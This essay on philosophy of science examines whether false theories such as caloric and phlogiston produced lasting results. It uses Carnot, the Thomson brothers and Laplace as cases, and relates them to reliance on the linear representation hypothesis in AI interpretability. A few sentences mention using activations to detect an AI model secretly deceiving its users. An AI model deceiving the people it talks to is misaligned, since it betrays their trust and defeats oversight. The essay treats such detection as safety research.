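# How False Scientific Theories Produced Lasting Results, and What This Means for AI Interpretability

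## Can a false theory give lasting results? The question and its background

Scientists have abandoned many theories whose results they still use. In the eighteenth century, physicists and chemists commonly thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. No such fluid exists, but some of the laws they worked out with its help are still in textbooks. In debating cases like this, philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether a theory's success is a reason to believe it, and how far to trust its results when the theory may be wrong. The same questions have come up in artificial intelligence, where researchers who study the inside of neural networks rely on unproven assumptions. One of the founders of that research has defended the practice by pointing to caloric.

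A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. An automatic training process, rather than a developer, sets the rules the network follows by adjusting the arithmetic in each layer until the outputs are good. The developers then have a working system but very little idea of how it works. In the field called interpretability, researchers try to work this out by examining the network's internals. Their basic data are activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input.

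Much of the interest comes from safety. Researchers who could read activations well enough might notice that a model was trying to deceive the person it was talking to. Lex Fridman gives this example at the start of *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024. He interviews Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two of Amodei's colleagues. One of them, Chris Olah, co-founded both Anthropic and this line of research.

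### Olah's argument from caloric

Olah and many of his colleagues work on the assumption that the linear representation hypothesis is true. This is roughly the claim that directions in the space of possible activations have meanings. Olah said that every naturally trained network he had seen was consistent with the hypothesis, though anyone can construct one by hand that is not, and that the question was still open for some very small models. He then asked, if researchers do not know that the hypothesis is true but invest in it as though it were, "isn't that dangerous?"

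Olah answered that there is virtue in taking a hypothesis seriously and pushing it as far as it will go, even if somebody may one day find a network that does not fit. Many scientific hypotheses turned out to be wrong, yet scientists learned a great deal by assuming them and seeing where they led. He borrowed the example of caloric from a colleague, the former physicist Tom Henighan. Caloric looks silly to anyone brought up on the modern theory of heat, but it is surprisingly hard to design an experiment that refutes it, and people who believed in it did useful work, including, by Olah's account, developing the first engines.

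Olah also argued that society gains from having people "almost irrationally dedicated" to different hypotheses, because most hypotheses fail and it is hard to keep up morale for years on one that probably will. When such a person fails, everyone else at least learns that someone tried hard and the idea did not work. Olah repeated the joke that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has discovered how the brain works every year for fifty years. He meant it as praise, since the habit led Hinton to some great work. His one condition was that a researcher should be able to "pop up and recognize the appropriate level of confidence" before going back to working as if the hypothesis were true.

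Olah called this attitude the heart of normal science, a term from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Normal science begins when a field agrees on a paradigm, an achievement such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, which its members then treat as the model for further work. They stop arguing about foundations and spend their careers measuring the paradigm's constants, improving its fit and extending it to new cases. Kuhn acknowledged that this work resembles an attempt to force nature into a "preformed and relatively inflexible box", and that scientists often do not see what will not fit. But he thought the narrowness was essential, because it drives people to study a small part of nature in a depth that nobody would otherwise attempt.

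Coulomb's law of electrical attraction is one of his examples. People who had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Coulomb built a special apparatus to measure the force between point charges, and he knew to measure this because he already believed that every particle of an electric fluid acts on every other particle at a distance. Physicists later abandoned the idea of an electric fluid but kept the law. The same chapter discusses the caloric theory, whose supporters could explain in several ways why a gas heats up under compression. They ran many experiments to decide among these explanations, and they assumed the theory was true both when designing the experiments and when interpreting the results.

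Kuhn wrote of what scientists achieve in such periods that "at least part of that achievement always proves to be permanent". This claim strongly supports Olah's view. But a handful of examples is weak evidence for "always", and Kuhn offered no way to tell in advance which part would last.

### Worth pursuing, or safe to rely on?

People can take two quite different claims from the caloric analogy. The first, more modest claim is that a hypothesis may be worth working on even if it is false. The second is that conclusions reached under a false hypothesis may still be safe to rely on. Evidence for the first claim gives very little support to the second.

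In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, a distinction that Fischer (2025) explains well in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. For Laudan, to accept a theory is to treat it "as if it were true", as a researcher does when deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer in a trial. To pursue a theory is only to work on it, and scientists often pursue theories that they have less reason to believe than the rivals. Otherwise no new theory could get started, because a new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than the one it challenges. Laudan proposed choosing what to pursue by how fast a research tradition solves problems. Fischer finds this of little help in choosing among new ideas, because Laudan did not explain how to measure the rate or weigh one problem against another.

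In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Treatments based on that view worked reasonably well, and a landmark study from 1954 suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless set out to show that bacteria caused many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel prize for it. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that they were rational to begin even though the balance of evidence was then against them, because some reasons to pursue a theory are not evidence for it. For example, being testable does little to make a theory probable, since most testable theories are false, but a test moves research forward whatever the result. *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons* argues that a better division of labour among researchers can also justify work on an improbable theory, which fits Olah's remark about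 society.

By these standards, there is a strong case for pursuing the linear representation hypothesis even if it is false. Researchers can keep deriving experiments from it, and they would learn something if it clearly failed.

However, if a laboratory releases a model because it found no sign of deception in the model's activations, it has accepted the hypothesis in Laudan's sense, much like the researcher who gives the volunteer the drug. Olah did not say that caloric justifies this, and his remark about the appropriate level of confidence suggests that he would want more justification. People did rely on the engines in his example, which makes the step tempting, but they could do so because anyone can see whether an engine runs, whatever heat is. It is much harder to see from outside whether a model is hiding something, which is a large part of why researchers want to look inside.

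### Does success show that a theory is true?

Someone who wants to rely on the conclusions needs a further argument, and the natural one is that methods built on the hypothesis work, so the hypothesis is probably right, or nearly so. Olah reasons this way later in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, where he counts the good results of one such method as "some non-trivial validation" of the ideas behind it.

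Scientific realism, in this debate, is the view that the success of our best theories is good reason to think them at least approximately true. Philosophers call the general argument for it the no-miracles argument. It is an inference to the best explanation: truth explains success better than luck does, so success is more likely to come from truth. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, traces the argument to J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam. Smart asked why galvanometers, which measure electric current, and cloud chambers, which show the tracks of charged particles, behave as physicists expect. This is unsurprising if electrons exist, but if they don't, physics has succeeded through "innumerable lucky accidents". Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Pizzochero objects that a coincidence, unlike a miracle,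 can be a good explanation, and he argues that it is the correct one for a famous success in the physics of metals.

The best-known reply came from Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. He counted a theory as successful if it explained a broad range of things and led to confirmed predictions. He then listed twelve successful theories whose central terms, as far as anyone can now judge, refer to nothing. They include theories of phlogiston, caloric, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, and the ether, an invisible medium thought to carry light. A theory about caloric can hardly be approximately true if there is no caloric, so a theory can succeed without being even roughly true. Laudan suggested that one could find half a dozen successful theories whose central terms refer to nothing for every one whose terms do refer.

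Some entries on Laudan's list are easy to dismiss, such as the medicine of the four humours, which few people today would rank with modern physics. The ether is harder to dismiss. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as a wave in the ether led to the surprising prediction that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found it. Laudan wrote, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" He also argued that truth does not guarantee success. Atoms exist, but the atomic theory of the eighteenth century worked so badly that most chemists gave it up.

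Laudan's list is a shaky basis for the pessimistic induction that many readers draw from it, which is that present theories will probably turn out false because past successful ones did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains why. Suppose that one theory in fifty is true, that all true theories succeed, and that 5 per cent of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are then true and successful, and 49 are false and successful. Most successful theories in this example are false, but success still raises the probability that a theory is true from 2 per cent to about 29. Counting successful false theories is therefore little help in judging how well success indicates truth unless one also knows how common true theories are, which nobody does.

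Laudan's sample is also weak, because he chose theories that had succeeded and then failed. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72 per cent of them and had abandoned only 15 per cent. Mizrahi's count does not settle the matter either, since scientists may yet abandon theories they accept today.

A more careful reading of Laudan survives these objections because it involves no prediction about current theories. A few solid cases are enough to show that a theory can succeed for reasons other than being true. Anyone who argues from a particular theory's success to its truth then has to explain why that kind of success indicates truth.

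### Novel predictions and durable results

Realists have mostly answered by asking for a stricter kind of success, the novel prediction. A theory may fit facts its makers already knew only because they adjusted it to fit. A novel prediction concerns a fact that was not used to build the theory. Karl Popper also required that the fact be unknown when the theory appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that this requirement makes the weight of evidence depend on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein, but he did not use it to construct general relativity, so his account of the drift still counts as novel on the looser definition.

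Philosophers disagree about why novelty should matter. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impressed the ignorant. Patrick Maher argued the other side with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, reports them correctly and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person predicts all 100 tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for the last toss, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more, because that person seems to have a reliable method. On this view, a novel prediction counts for more because it is a sign that the theorist has found something real.

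Requiring novel predictions shortens Laudan's list but still leaves some theories on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) names the ether theory of light and the caloric theory of heat as mature theories that made successful novel predictions.

A framework is a set of assumptions about what exists and how it behaves, within which researchers pose and answer questions. A durable result, such as Coulomb's law, is a law, prediction, measurement or method that scientists still accept after giving up the framework that produced it. Although researchers can recognise a novel prediction while they still believe the theory, they have to wait until the theory has been abandoned to know whether a result is durable. Interpretability researchers are still working within their frameworks, so the history would help them most if something visible at the time, such as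 a novel prediction, had regularly distinguished the results that lasted.

Finding out takes more than a list of theories. Five questions need answers in each case:

1. What exactly was false? A theory can be wrong about what exists, or only about how it behaves.
2. What succeeded, and did the success include any novel predictions?
3. Did the success make use of the false part? Many realists now hold that only the parts of a theory that did the work deserve belief, and in some cases the false part may have been idle.
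4. What survived: an equation, a measurement, a practical method, or something of the theory's picture of the world?
5. Could anyone have told at the time which results would last? The philosopher Kyle Stanford has objected that realists use present-day science to decide which parts of an old theory were true, and then use it again to decide which parts were responsible for its success, so that the two are almost bound to match. People working inside a framework have no later science to consult.

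## Caloric: heat as a fluid, and the laws that outlived it

Supporters of caloric believed it was a real substance, like water or oxygen. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier coined the name, which first appeared in print in 1787, and included caloric in his first table of the chemical elements. Votsis, in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, lists the properties that caloric's supporters discussed most. They described it as a springy, almost weightless fluid whose particles repelled one another but clung to ordinary matter. A body became hotter when caloric built up in it. Nobody could create or destroy caloric, so any that left one body had to enter another.

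These few assumptions explained a lot. In this theory, bodies expand when heated because the caloric inside them pushes outwards. Melting ice takes in a great deal of heat but stays at 0 °C. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained this by supposing that the heat had become latent, a form that does not affect a thermometer. Black also found that equal weights of different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. Experimenters later measured both quantities, latent heat and specific heat, and physicists still use them.

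Caloric theory was wrong about what heat is and how it behaves. Work can turn into heat and heat into work, so the amount of heat can change, whereas the theory treated it as fixed. This error doesn't matter when no work is done. Someone mixing hot and cold water can treat heat as a fluid that moves from one to the other and still get the right answer. The error matters much more for an engine, because its purpose is to do work.

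### Carnot's two engines

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, in which he asked how much work an engine could get from a given quantity of heat. Engineers did not know whether there was a limit, or whether an engine running on alcohol or mercury vapour might do better than one running on steam. Carnot concluded that there is a limit, and that it is the same for every design and working fluid. It depends only on the temperatures of the source that supplies the heat and the colder place where the engine discharges it.

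Carnot compared the engine to a waterwheel. Water does work as it falls from a higher level to a lower one, and none of it disappears on the way. He thought that caloric likewise does work as it falls from the boiler to the condenser, the cold part of a steam engine where the steam turns back into water. Heat that flows from hot to cold without driving anything is wasted, so the best engine would let heat flow only across extremely small differences of temperature. Such an engine would be reversible, meaning that the slightest push could make it run backwards and use work to lift caloric from cold to hot.

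Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, sets out Carnot's proof, which is easier to follow with some made-up numbers:

1. A reversible engine takes 100 units of caloric from the boiler, does 20 units of work, and passes all 100 units of caloric to the condenser.
2. Run backwards, the same engine uses up 20 units of work and lifts 100 units of caloric from the condenser to the boiler.
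3. Suppose that somebody has a better engine, which gets 25 units of work from 100 units of caloric. Let it drive the reversible engine backwards.
4. The better engine carries 100 units of caloric down, and the reversible engine carries 100 back up. The boiler and condenser end exactly as they began, but 5 units of work remain.

The pair of engines could produce work from nothing forever. Carnot took this to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. The argument holds for any working substance, so all such reversible engines must be equally efficient.

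Carnot relies on conservation of caloric in the last step, where he claims that the boiler and condenser end as they began. On the modern view, an engine that does 25 units of work uses up 25 units of heat, if both are measured in the same units. The better engine therefore passes only 75 of its 100 units of heat to the condenser. The reversible engine uses 20 units of work, so it draws only 80 units of heat from the condenser to return 100 to the boiler. The boiler ends as it began, but the condenser has lost 5 units of heat, equal to the work left over. Energy is conserved, so Carnot's contradiction disappears. His conclusion is still correct, but proving it requires an assumption he did not make, that no machine can keep turning the heat of a single body into work with no other effect. This is one form of the second law of thermodynamics.

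Norton calls Carnot's belief in conserved caloric a "fortuitous error" because it led Carnot to the right model of an engine. If caloric is conserved, any that enters an engine has to leave it, so Carnot's engine needed somewhere colder for the caloric to go. This cold reservoir turned out to be essential. Someone who knew that heat can become work would naturally have started by looking for an engine that converted all of its heat and discharged none. Carnot could also do without a second law, and Norton points out that Carnot needed only the part of the first law (the conservation of energy) that forbids creating work from nothing.

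Carnot's argument succeeded partly for reasons that had little to do with caloric. Norton mainly argues that Sadi Carnot took the idea of reversibility from his father Lazare, who in 1783 had published a general theory of ordinary machines such as winches and waterwheels. Lazare showed that a machine wastes least when its parts never strike one another suddenly, and he identified a class of smooth motions that could run equally well in reverse. Sadi applied the same idea to heat engines, treating sudden drops in temperature as the source of waste in place of sudden shocks.

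### A prediction about ice

The young Scottish physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, learned of Carnot's book from another French engineer's paper and searched the bookshops of Paris for a copy without success, according to a biography published by the National Academies. He eventually became the chief promoter of Carnot's theory in Britain. He reasoned that if heat does work only when it falls in temperature, then moving heat between two bodies at the same temperature should require no net work. This led him to the strange conclusion that it should be possible to freeze water at 0 °C with no net work, by passing its heat to surroundings also at 0 °C.

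His brother James, an engineer, saw a problem. Water expands when it freezes, so it could push a piston and do work, and that work would come from nothing. His paper *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point*, read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in January 1849, offered a solution. Water that pushes against a piston is under pressure, and if pressure lowers its freezing point, the water is slightly colder than its surroundings as it freezes. Moving its heat to the warmer surroundings then takes work, so the process no longer produces work from nothing.

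James went on to calculate the size of the effect. He imagined an engine consisting of a cylinder of ice under a piston, with two large lakes as its hot and cold reservoirs:

1. The cylinder stands in a lake at 0 °C while the operator pushes the piston down. Ice melts, taking in heat from the lake, until there is one cubic foot of water. The contents shrink by 0.087 cubic feet, because ice takes up more room than water.
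2. The operator insulates the cylinder and pushes a little harder, raising the pressure by an amount *p*. The mixture cools to its new freezing point, *t* degrees below zero.
3. The cylinder stands in a second lake at that lower temperature. The water freezes, drives the piston up against the higher pressure and gives out heat, until it has given out as much as it took in from the first lake.
4. The operator insulates the cylinder again and brings it back to its original pressure and temperature.

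The piston moves out against a higher pressure than it moved in, so each stroke yields 0.087 × *p* foot-pounds of work. The heat needed to melt the ice is 4,925 units, one unit being the heat that warms a pound of water by 1 °C, and this heat has fallen through *t* degrees. To find how much work that fall should give, James used measurements on steam. They showed that one unit of heat falling through one degree near the freezing point yields 4.97 foot-pounds. By Carnot's theorem, ice must give the same return as steam, so

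4,925 × 4.97 × *t* = 0.087 × *p*.

An atmosphere is 2,120 pounds per square foot, which makes *t* equal to 0.0075 °C, or 0.0135 °F, for each additional atmosphere.

James did no experiment. He thought nobody had noticed the change only because it was so small. William had a thermometer made with ether instead of mercury, so sensitive that one degree Fahrenheit moved the column more than two inches. He sealed it inside a second glass tube to keep the pressure off the bulb, lowered it into a strong glass cylinder full of ice and water, and forced a piston down with a screw. The column fell at once, and rose again when he released the pressure. He reported the first result the same day, 10 January 1850, in a letter to Michael Faraday that historians have published as *William Thomson to Faraday*. He then made two more careful measurements, which he published that year in *The Effect of Pressure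 in Lowering the Freezing-Point of Water Experimentally Demonstrated*.

| Added pressure (atmospheres) | Predicted fall (°F) | Measured fall (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| about 19 (first trial) | 0.256 | 0.25 |
| 8.1 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 16.8 | 0.227 | 0.232 |

All three measurements are within 3 per cent of the prediction. William was surprised, and put the closeness down partly to chance, because he had measured the pressure and calibrated the thermometer so roughly. Chance may explain the last few per cent of the agreement, but it is very unlikely to produce an effect in the right direction and of almost exactly the right size three times. The prediction also passes Popper's test of novelty, the strictest one, because nobody had observed the effect before James worked it out. It is hard to think of better evidence for a theory, even though this theory wrongly assumed that heat cannot be destroyed.

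James knew that this was the weak point. In the third step, he let the ice-engine give out as much heat as it had taken in. He wrote in a footnote that this step raised difficult questions about whether heat could turn into work, but he went ahead on the "almost universally adopted supposition of the perfect conservation of heat".

### Why the false assumption did no harm

Modern physics gives the same figure by a short route. Put a kilogram of ice through a very small version of James's cycle. The work done is the extra pressure Δp times the change in volume ΔV, and the heat taken in is the latent heat L. A reversible engine working across a small temperature difference ΔT turns a fraction ΔT/T of its heat into work, where T is the temperature measured from absolute zero. So ΔpΔV = LΔT/T, and for very small changes this becomes

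dT/dp = TΔV/L.

For ice, T is 273 kelvin, L is 334,000 joules, and ΔV is −0.0000907 cubic metres, negative because ice shrinks as it melts. The melting point therefore falls by 0.0075 °C per atmosphere, exactly what James published. The match was partly luck, because two errors cancelled. By modern measurements, his figure for the expansion of water was about 4 per cent too low, and so was the product of the two numbers on the other side of his equation.

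James assumed that heat was conserved, so that the heat leaving the engine equalled the heat entering it. This barely affected his answer because the engine works across a tiny difference of temperature. The fraction of heat that turns into work is ΔT/T, which for one atmosphere is 0.0075 divided by 273, so he was wrong by about one part in 36,000. Over a large difference the same assumption fails badly. A perfect engine with its boiler at 150 °C and its condenser at 40 °C would turn 26 per cent of its heat into work, but Carnot would have expected all of that heat to reach the condenser.

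James could have worked this out himself, because the English physicist James Joule had already published estimates of the work needed to produce a unit of heat. By those estimates, if all the work from one stroke of the ice-engine had come from the heat, about one part in 37,000 of the heat would have been lost. So anyone who doubted the conservation of heat could have shown in 1849 that the numerical result hardly depended on it.

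The same defence does not work for Carnot's theorem, which James also needed to justify applying a figure from steam to ice. In Carnot's proof, the heat missing from the condenser is exactly as large as the work that seems to come from nothing, however close the two temperatures are, so neglecting the heat would mean neglecting the work too. James's original worry has the same flaw. If pressure did not lower the freezing point, his piston would draw its work from the heat of the surroundings, which conservation of energy permits. Both conclusions were right because of the second law, which neither Carnot nor James had stated.

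### The speed of sound

Isaac Newton calculated the speed of sound by taking the square root of the pressure of the air divided by its density. For air at 0 °C this gives about 280 metres per second, but the true speed is 331. Finn's *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* traces more than a century of attempts to close the gap. Newton suggested that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly, and that these take up a tenth of the distance. This raised his figure from 979 feet per second to 1,088, and he thought water vapour might raise it to 1,142, the value experimenters had found. In 1759 the mathematician Leonhard Euler admitted that nobody knew what caused the gap.

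By 1802 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had found why Newton's calculated speed of sound was too low. A sound wave squeezes the air and so heats it. The squeezing is too brief for the heat to escape, but Newton had in effect assumed that it does and that the temperature stays the same. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster.

To get a number, Laplace needed to know how much harder, which depends on two specific heats. Air that is free to expand takes more heat to warm by a degree than air in a closed container, and the ratio is about 1.4. Multiplying Newton's speed by the square root of this ratio gives 280 × √1.4, or about 331.

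Laplace stated this rule correctly in 1816, but nobody had yet measured the ratio well, so he tried to derive it from the caloric theory. Delaroche and Bérard had found that raising the pressure of air by 36 per cent raised the heat it gave off by 24 per cent. Laplace took these figures to show how much caloric the air contained, divided the first by the second to get a ratio of 1.5, and calculated a speed of sound of 345 metres per second. He was pleased with the result, because the measured speed under the same conditions was 337. However, Finn explains that the data were wrong. The second figure should also have been about 36 per cent, which would have made the ratio 1 and left Newton's error uncorrected.

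In 1821 Laplace published a new theory of caloric, which fitted the same faulty data but predicted too high a speed for sound. To fix this, he supposed that some of the heat escaped after all. A year later he decided that it became latent instead. Because he could adjust caloric to fit whatever he needed, its agreement with the data was little evidence that the theory was true.

His last calculation, in 1823, was much better evidence. By then Gay-Lussac and Welter had measured the ratio directly as 1.3748, by letting air compress suddenly and observing the pressure. Laplace put their number into his rule and came within 1 per cent of the newest measurement of the speed of sound. Finn calls this calculation essentially independent of any theory of heat. Popper would not have counted the result as a novel prediction, because the speed of sound had long been known. It does count under the looser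 definition, because no measurement of sound was used to find the ratio.

### Did the success depend on caloric?

Philosophers still disagree about whether Laplace needed a material caloric, because the answer matters a great deal to realists who want to credit only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Stathis Psillos, who defends that kind of realism, argued in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) that the laws of heat measurement, the laws of sudden compression and Carnot's theory were all independent of the assumption that heat is a substance. Laplace's prediction needs only the premise that no heat enters or leaves the air as the wave goes by, which is equally true whether heat is a fluid or a motion.

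Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replied that beliefs about material caloric, though false, were central to the theory's successes. Votsis explains that Laplace thought of compression as squeezing caloric out of the air, and that no other theory at the time could plausibly explain why compression heats air. Votsis adds that Laplace's follower Poisson later derived a general law of sudden compression from the assumption that caloric consists of particles that repel one another. The Victorian historian William Whewell had formed an impression similar to Chang's in 1858, when he wrote that Laplace's hypothesis about gases "goes entirely upon the materiality" of heat.

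Chang is right about how Laplace and his followers reasoned, as Votsis also concludes, but this does not show that the prediction needed caloric. Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, proposes a stricter test, in which an assumption is essential only if no weaker part of it would have been enough. He imagines a Newton who believed that a demigod inside every body pulls on the demigods in all the others, with a force that follows the usual law of gravity. This theory would predict the planets' motions perfectly, but so would the law alone, so we should not credit the demigods with the success. By this test caloric was not essential to predicting the speed of sound, because in his 1823 calculation Laplace used a measured ratio in place of the one his theory had previously supplied.

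Carnot's proof is a harder case for Psillos. Psillos points out that Carnot avoided relying on conserved heat when he described the engine's cycle, and Chang agrees that the lasting parts of Carnot's work did not depend on caloric. But in Norton's reconstruction, the two-engine proof does depend on conserved heat, and no weaker version of that assumption would make the proof work. A selective realist can answer that James Thomson's prediction needed only Carnot's theorem, not his proof. This is a good answer, but in 1849 the proof was the main reason to believe the theorem. Alai accepts the general difficulty and holds that nobody can tell in advance which assumptions are essential in his sense.

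Some researchers at the time kept their results separate from their picture of heat. Lavoisier and Laplace noted in their joint work on specific heats that the nature of heat made little difference to the measurements. Carnot wrote that the theory of heat he relied on did not seem to be of "unquestionable solidity". Psillos takes such remarks as evidence that leading scientists never fully committed to caloric. Kyle Stanford replies that the remarks are unrepresentative, and that Lavoisier in particular used caloric constantly in his explanations. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical evidence can settle this dispute over what Black and Lavoisier believed. Votsis seems right that the dispute is beside the point, since scientists can be mistaken about which of their own assumptions they need.

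### How the theory ended

In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, was supervising the boring of cannon in Munich when he noticed that the metal kept giving off heat as long as the boring continued. He argued that no body could contain an unlimited supply of a material substance, so heat must be motion. The chemist Humphry Davy reached the same conclusion after rubbing two pieces of ice together until they melted. Votsis explains that neither man refuted the caloric theory. A cannon can't be bored forever, so Rumford had shown only that friction releases a great deal of heat, and a supporter of the theory could reply that boring squeezed caloric out of the metal. Davy's ice might have picked up heat from its surroundings.

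Brush, in *The Wave Theory of Heat*, dates the peak of caloric's popularity to about 1825, a generation after these experiments. The theory then declined, mainly because of research on radiant heat rather than engines. Experimenters found that the heat radiating from a hot body reflects, bends and interferes as light does, and most physicists concluded that light and heat were basically the same. When they accepted that light was a wave, many decided that heat was a vibration too. Brush argues that the caloric theory was almost dead by the time modern thermodynamics replaced it. But in 1849 James Thomson could still call belief in the conservation of heat almost universal, so physicists had evidently begun to abandon the idea that heat was a fluid while still believing, wrongly, that its quantity was conserved.

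Joule's experiments removed that as well. He used falling weights to turn a paddle in a tank of water and found that the same amount of work always produced the same amount of heat, which contradicted the idea that heat was a fluid that could not be created.

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius rebuilt Carnot's theory around Joule's result in 1850, and William Thomson did the same in 1851. They kept the reversible cycle, the cold reservoir and the theorem that the best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold reservoirs. They replaced the conservation of heat with the conservation of energy, which left the proof of the theorem without a premise it needed. To fill the gap, Clausius assumed that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change, and Thomson assumed that no engine can get work by cooling a body below the temperature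 of everything around it.

Clausius later found that heat divided by absolute temperature, which he named entropy, does pass through a reversible engine undiminished. The work done by a reversible engine equals the entropy that passes through it times the difference in temperature, just as the work done by falling water equals its weight times the height of the fall. Carnot's comparison with the waterwheel was therefore sound, although he misidentified the quantity that falls, and this makes the survival of so much of his theory less surprising. In *A Frame Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, Votsis and Schurz (2011) compare the claims of the caloric theory with those of its successor more systematically, and conclude that what science gets right about the unobservable world is its structure.

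### Olah's two remarks about caloric

Olah said that believers in caloric developed the first combustion engines. The dates give this claim little support. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, 75 years before the word caloric appeared in print. James Watt patented an improved version in 1769. Watt knew Black and his work on latent heat, but Lavoisier had not yet published a theory of caloric. If Olah meant engines that burn their fuel inside the cylinder, the brothers Nicéphore and Claude Niépce fit the claim better. They patented one in 1807, when caloric was the dominant theory, and used it to power a boat on the river Saône. The timing does not show that the brothers believed in caloric or that the theory helped them. Nikolaus Otto's four-stroke engine, the ancestor of the one in most petrol cars, dates from 1876, about 25 years after physicists had abandoned caloric.

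The engines generally came first, and people developed the theory later to try to understand them. Carnot's theorem would have been a stronger example for Olah, because the false belief in caloric demonstrably shaped Carnot's reasoning, and engineers still use the theorem to judge how much an engine could be improved.

His other remark, that it is surprisingly hard to refute caloric by experiment, holds up well for the period before Joule. The obvious test would have been to measure whether less heat left a steam engine than entered it. But the steam engines of Carnot's day turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, and a shortfall that small is easy to attribute to a leaky boiler. Joule avoided this difficulty by converting work into heat instead. All the work done by his falling weights became heat in the water, where he could measure it with a thermometer.

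## Phlogiston: the substance that burning was thought to release

While Lavoisier was adding caloric to the list of chemical elements, he was trying to rid chemistry of another invisible substance, phlogiston. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl had popularized the idea early in the eighteenth century, taking the name from a Greek word for combustible. Stahl held that everything that burns contains phlogiston, which escapes in the fire. He thought metals contained it too, and lost it when they rusted or crumbled to powder in a furnace, leaving an earthy residue that chemists called a calx. Many ores are calxes, so in Stahl's theory a smelter makes metal by putting phlogiston back. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so he took it to be a rich source of phlogiston.

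*The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes the experiments behind this idea. Melted tin forms a layer of ash, but the ash turns back into tin if someone stirs in a little oil, pitch or animal fat. Sulphuric acid does not burn, but when Stahl mixed it with powdered charcoal he obtained sulphur, which catches fire more easily than charcoal does. In each case a property seemed to pass from one body to another, and Stahl reasonably inferred that a substance had carried it. However, the experiments could not show that this substance was phlogiston rather than something else that moved at the same time.

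The theory also explained why a flame goes out in a sealed jar. It held that air can absorb only so much phlogiston, so burning stops when the air is full. The English chemist Joseph Priestley applied the same idea to breathing. He thought the lungs released phlogiston into the air. Stahl had already suggested that plants remove it.

### What the theory got right

A log fire, a rusting nail and a breathing animal do not look alike. Phlogiston theorists correctly treated them as one kind of process, and correctly saw smelting as its reverse. They were also right that the two are linked by a transfer, so that a calx can become metal while charcoal burns beside it. Here is what happens to lead, in both vocabularies:

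| What the chemist does | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Heats lead in air | lead → calx + phlogiston | lead + oxygen → lead oxide |
| Heats the calx with charcoal | calx + phlogiston from the charcoal → lead | lead oxide + carbon → lead + carbon dioxide |

Lavoisier said that a body gained oxygen where phlogiston theorists said that it lost phlogiston, so in simple cases anyone could translate one theory into the other. Henry Cavendish, a phlogiston theorist and careful experimenter, noticed this in 1784 and thought it would be very hard to decide between the two by experiment. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (Chang, 2010) reports that Cavendish kept the phlogiston theory because it explained everything "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory.

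### Priestley's experiment with red lead

In 1766 Cavendish studied a gas that comes off when certain metals dissolve in dilute acid. He called the gas, now known as hydrogen, inflammable air, and suggested that it was formed by phlogiston escaping from the metal. By 1782 the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan was arguing that inflammable air was phlogiston itself, and Priestley came to agree.

If they were right, a calx heated in inflammable air should absorb the gas and turn into metal without charcoal. Priestley put red lead, a calx of lead, in a glass vessel of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with sunlight focused through a large lens. The calx became lead, and almost all the gas disappeared. Of the other gases he tried, only ammonia disappeared, and less of it did. Priestley wrote in 1783 that the calx was "actually imbibing something from the air", and that this could only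 be phlogiston. The philosopher Alan Musgrave, whose account Chang discusses, counts this as a successful novel prediction.

In modern terms, the red lead contained oxygen, which combined with the hydrogen to make water:

Pb₃O₄ + 4H₂ → 3Pb + 4H₂O.

None of the hydrogen went into the lead. Priestley had run the experiment over water, so he did not notice the new water that formed. Lavoisier spotted the mistake the same year, after Cavendish's assistant told him that burning hydrogen in oxygen produces water. Priestley then repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water himself.

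Weighing the lead would also have exposed the error. If 100 grams of red lead had simply absorbed the missing gas, it would have become about 101 grams of metal. It actually becomes about 91 grams, because it loses its oxygen.

Priestley's prediction came true, as James Thomson's about ice later did, but Priestley drew a false conclusion from it. The prediction depended only on the correct claim that hydrogen can turn a calx into metal, as charcoal does. By Alai's test, the claim that hydrogen enters the metal was not essential to the prediction.

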